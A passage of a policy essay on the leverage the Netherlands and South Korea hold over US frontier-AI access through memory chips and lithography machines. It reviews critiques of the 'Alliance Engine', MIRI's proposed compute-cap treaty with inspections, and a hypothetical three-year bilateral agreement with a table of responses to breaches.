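Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that any group trying to build an independent set of AI technologies will have serious collective-action problems, and says that Washington might see such a project as a challenge to its security and try to stop it through separate deals with individual countries. Countries that are content with ordinary AI for most purposes may still want guaranteed access to the best models for a few, so Washington would have something to offer each of them. Chatham House describes a precedent in which the United Arab Emirates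 aligned itself with the United States and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme.

Withdrawing military protection is a clumsy threat, however. If Washington pulled troops out of South Korea because Seoul had held back memory chips, it would weaken its own position in Asia and raise the risk of a war that could destroy the memory factories. Abandoning Taiwan would be even more dangerous for American AI, at least until Arizona can make far more chips. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* notes that even the Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy listed alliances among the country's advantages. Washington is more likely to use small threats, such as delaying an arms shipment or taking a harder line on the cost of keeping troops abroad, and these might be enough to sway Taiwan.

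Washington could also offer protection as part of what allies get for giving up frontier AI. But it has already promised to defend South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so it would have to offer something new, such as more troops or a firmer nuclear commitment. Allies would value the offer less if they doubted the existing promises, which Bergen and Nussbaum describe as already shaken by President Trump's wavering commitment to NATO. Such doubts weaken the threat as well as the offer, especially in Europe.

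Allies seem much more likely to make joint purchases, share data centres and set common standards than to impose a joint embargo. The first three measures would give them more choice of AI suppliers without forcing Seoul or Taipei into an open dispute.

### The "Alliance Engine" and its critics

Leicht told Reed that the best outcome would be a supply chain integrated across the whole alliance, in which the middle powers and the United States each do what they are good at. Leicht's 2026 essay, the "Alliance Engine", applies this to industry. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, summarises it as a proposal for Europe to combine its factories, industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The data would stay on local computers and both sides would share the profits. Europe would have no frontier models of its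 own and would rely for protection on American companies' need for its factories.

Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that this protection would fail because profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. A manufacturer that has built one company's model into all its systems can't easily leave, and the model would also have taken in the manufacturer's prices, contracts and trade secrets. Caffarra adds that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable, and recalls that European companies once expected fair terms from American search engines and app stores.

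This is a strong objection to relying on one supplier but a weaker one to using several. Florian Douetteau, head of the French AI company Dataiku, said after the June order that no reasonable business could still depend on a single foreign model. Caffarra also points to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, as an alternative that companies in Europe already use. Switching would still be expensive, but a factory that had kept a second model working could threaten to switch.

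An alliance based on memory chips and lithography machines would give the allies more leverage over Washington than one based on industrial data, as long as American companies can't buy the chips and machines elsewhere. A factory can't take back what a model has already learned from its records. SK Hynix and ASML would keep their leverage for longer because their customers depend on continued deliveries.

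### Chokepoints as a means of enforcement

The same narrow supply chain could help enforce limits that both sides want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs but leaves today's AI in use. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they chose to control hardware because software is much harder to monitor and most AI chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

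Members would track chips from the factory and gather them into monitored data centres. According to a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, countries that join would be able to use the coalition's supervised computing power, while those that stay out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking machines. Inspectors could demand access within 24 hours when they had good reason for concern. A country that wanted to leave would first have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

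Allied chipmaking states would have a much stronger position in this arrangement than in a one-sided bargain, because the United States would accept limits too. If an American company broke those limits, the Dutch and Koreans could help enforce the agreement by withholding chipmaking machines and memory chips. Their export laws would also be better suited to enforcing the agreement than to seeking access to American models.

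In a one-sided bargain, by contrast, the ally would have to police itself. If South Korea had a secret laboratory, SK Hynix's reports of memory shipments would reveal it, but the South Korean government would have a strong incentive to suppress them, so the United States would need its own inspectors.

Hardware controls also weaken over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would then take 10^26 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. If the agreement had a fixed limit of 10^26, an ally could soon match today's best model without exceeding it.

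If Washington only wants to stay ahead, that might not matter much, because American companies would benefit from the same improvements. If it wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, it would have to keep lowering the limit, and the ally would give up more each time. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts some research.

Training is easier to restrict than use. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Nobody can prove that every copy of a finished model is gone, so an agreement has to catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

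### A Dutch and Korean agreement

Suppose the Netherlands and South Korea offer Washington a three-year agreement on these terms:

- Nobody in either country uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Smaller models are allowed, so both countries keep engineers who know how to train them.
- Both governments declare every cluster above the threshold in the November rule, about 760 H100s, and admit American inspectors every three months.
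- Any AI model on sale in the United States goes on sale in both countries the same day, with the same abilities. Congress writes this into law, since a company's promise couldn't bind the Commerce Department.
- Washington gives 60 days' notice before it suspends access for a whole country. It can still block individual customers who misuse a model.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML keep supplying American customers on normal commercial terms while access continues.

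Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, long enough for three inspections. A cluster of 100,000 could finish in a month, but it would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A Dutch company could also download a Chinese model and improve it with a small amount of extra training, which would keep it within the limit but might leave Washington feeling cheated.

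To check the American side, the allies could send the same test questions from Amsterdam, Seoul and New York and compare the answers.

| Breach | Response | When it would hurt | Risk for the side responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington cuts off access | Korean companies delay high-bandwidth memory | When American stocks run out | Loss of American parts and servicing |
| Washington cuts off access | The Hague delays ASML's machines or servicing | Weeks to months for servicing, longer for new machines | Loss of light sources; a weak basis in Dutch law |
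| Washington cuts off access | Both countries train a large model | Probably after a year or more | Washington could refuse them new processors |
| An ally trains above the limit | Washington suspends access | After the notice period | Lost sales for American AI companies |
| An ally trains above the limit | Washington requires licences for new AI processors | Within months; installed processors keep working | Lost sales for Nvidia; less allied cooperation |
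| South Korea trains above the limit | Washington withholds parts for memory factories | Within months | Less memory for American processors |

The allies' main weakness is the delay before their threats take effect. If Washington ignored the notice period and cut off both countries on 1 March, their companies would lose the models that day. If Seoul took a month to decide on a response and American buyers had two months of memory in stock, processor output would start to fall around 1 June. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, so a similar one would end long before Korean retaliation had any effect.

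The allies could shorten the delay by writing the response into commercial contracts. If access stopped, SK Hynix and Samsung could offer the next shipments to other buyers without waiting for the South Korean government to decide, which would save about a month. BIS might respond by requiring licences for those sales, since the memory is already subject to American export law.

A better protection would be to keep a reserve copy of each model in a guarded data centre in each country. If Washington broke the agreement, the allies could run the copy for six months while their own measures took effect. Washington would dislike this, because someone could steal the copy or an ally might refuse to return it, and it would probably refuse to include Mythos 5. But without a reserve copy, or something else that works as quickly, the Dutch and Koreans would be giving up their own frontier models for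 access that Washington could withdraw months before their measures took effect.
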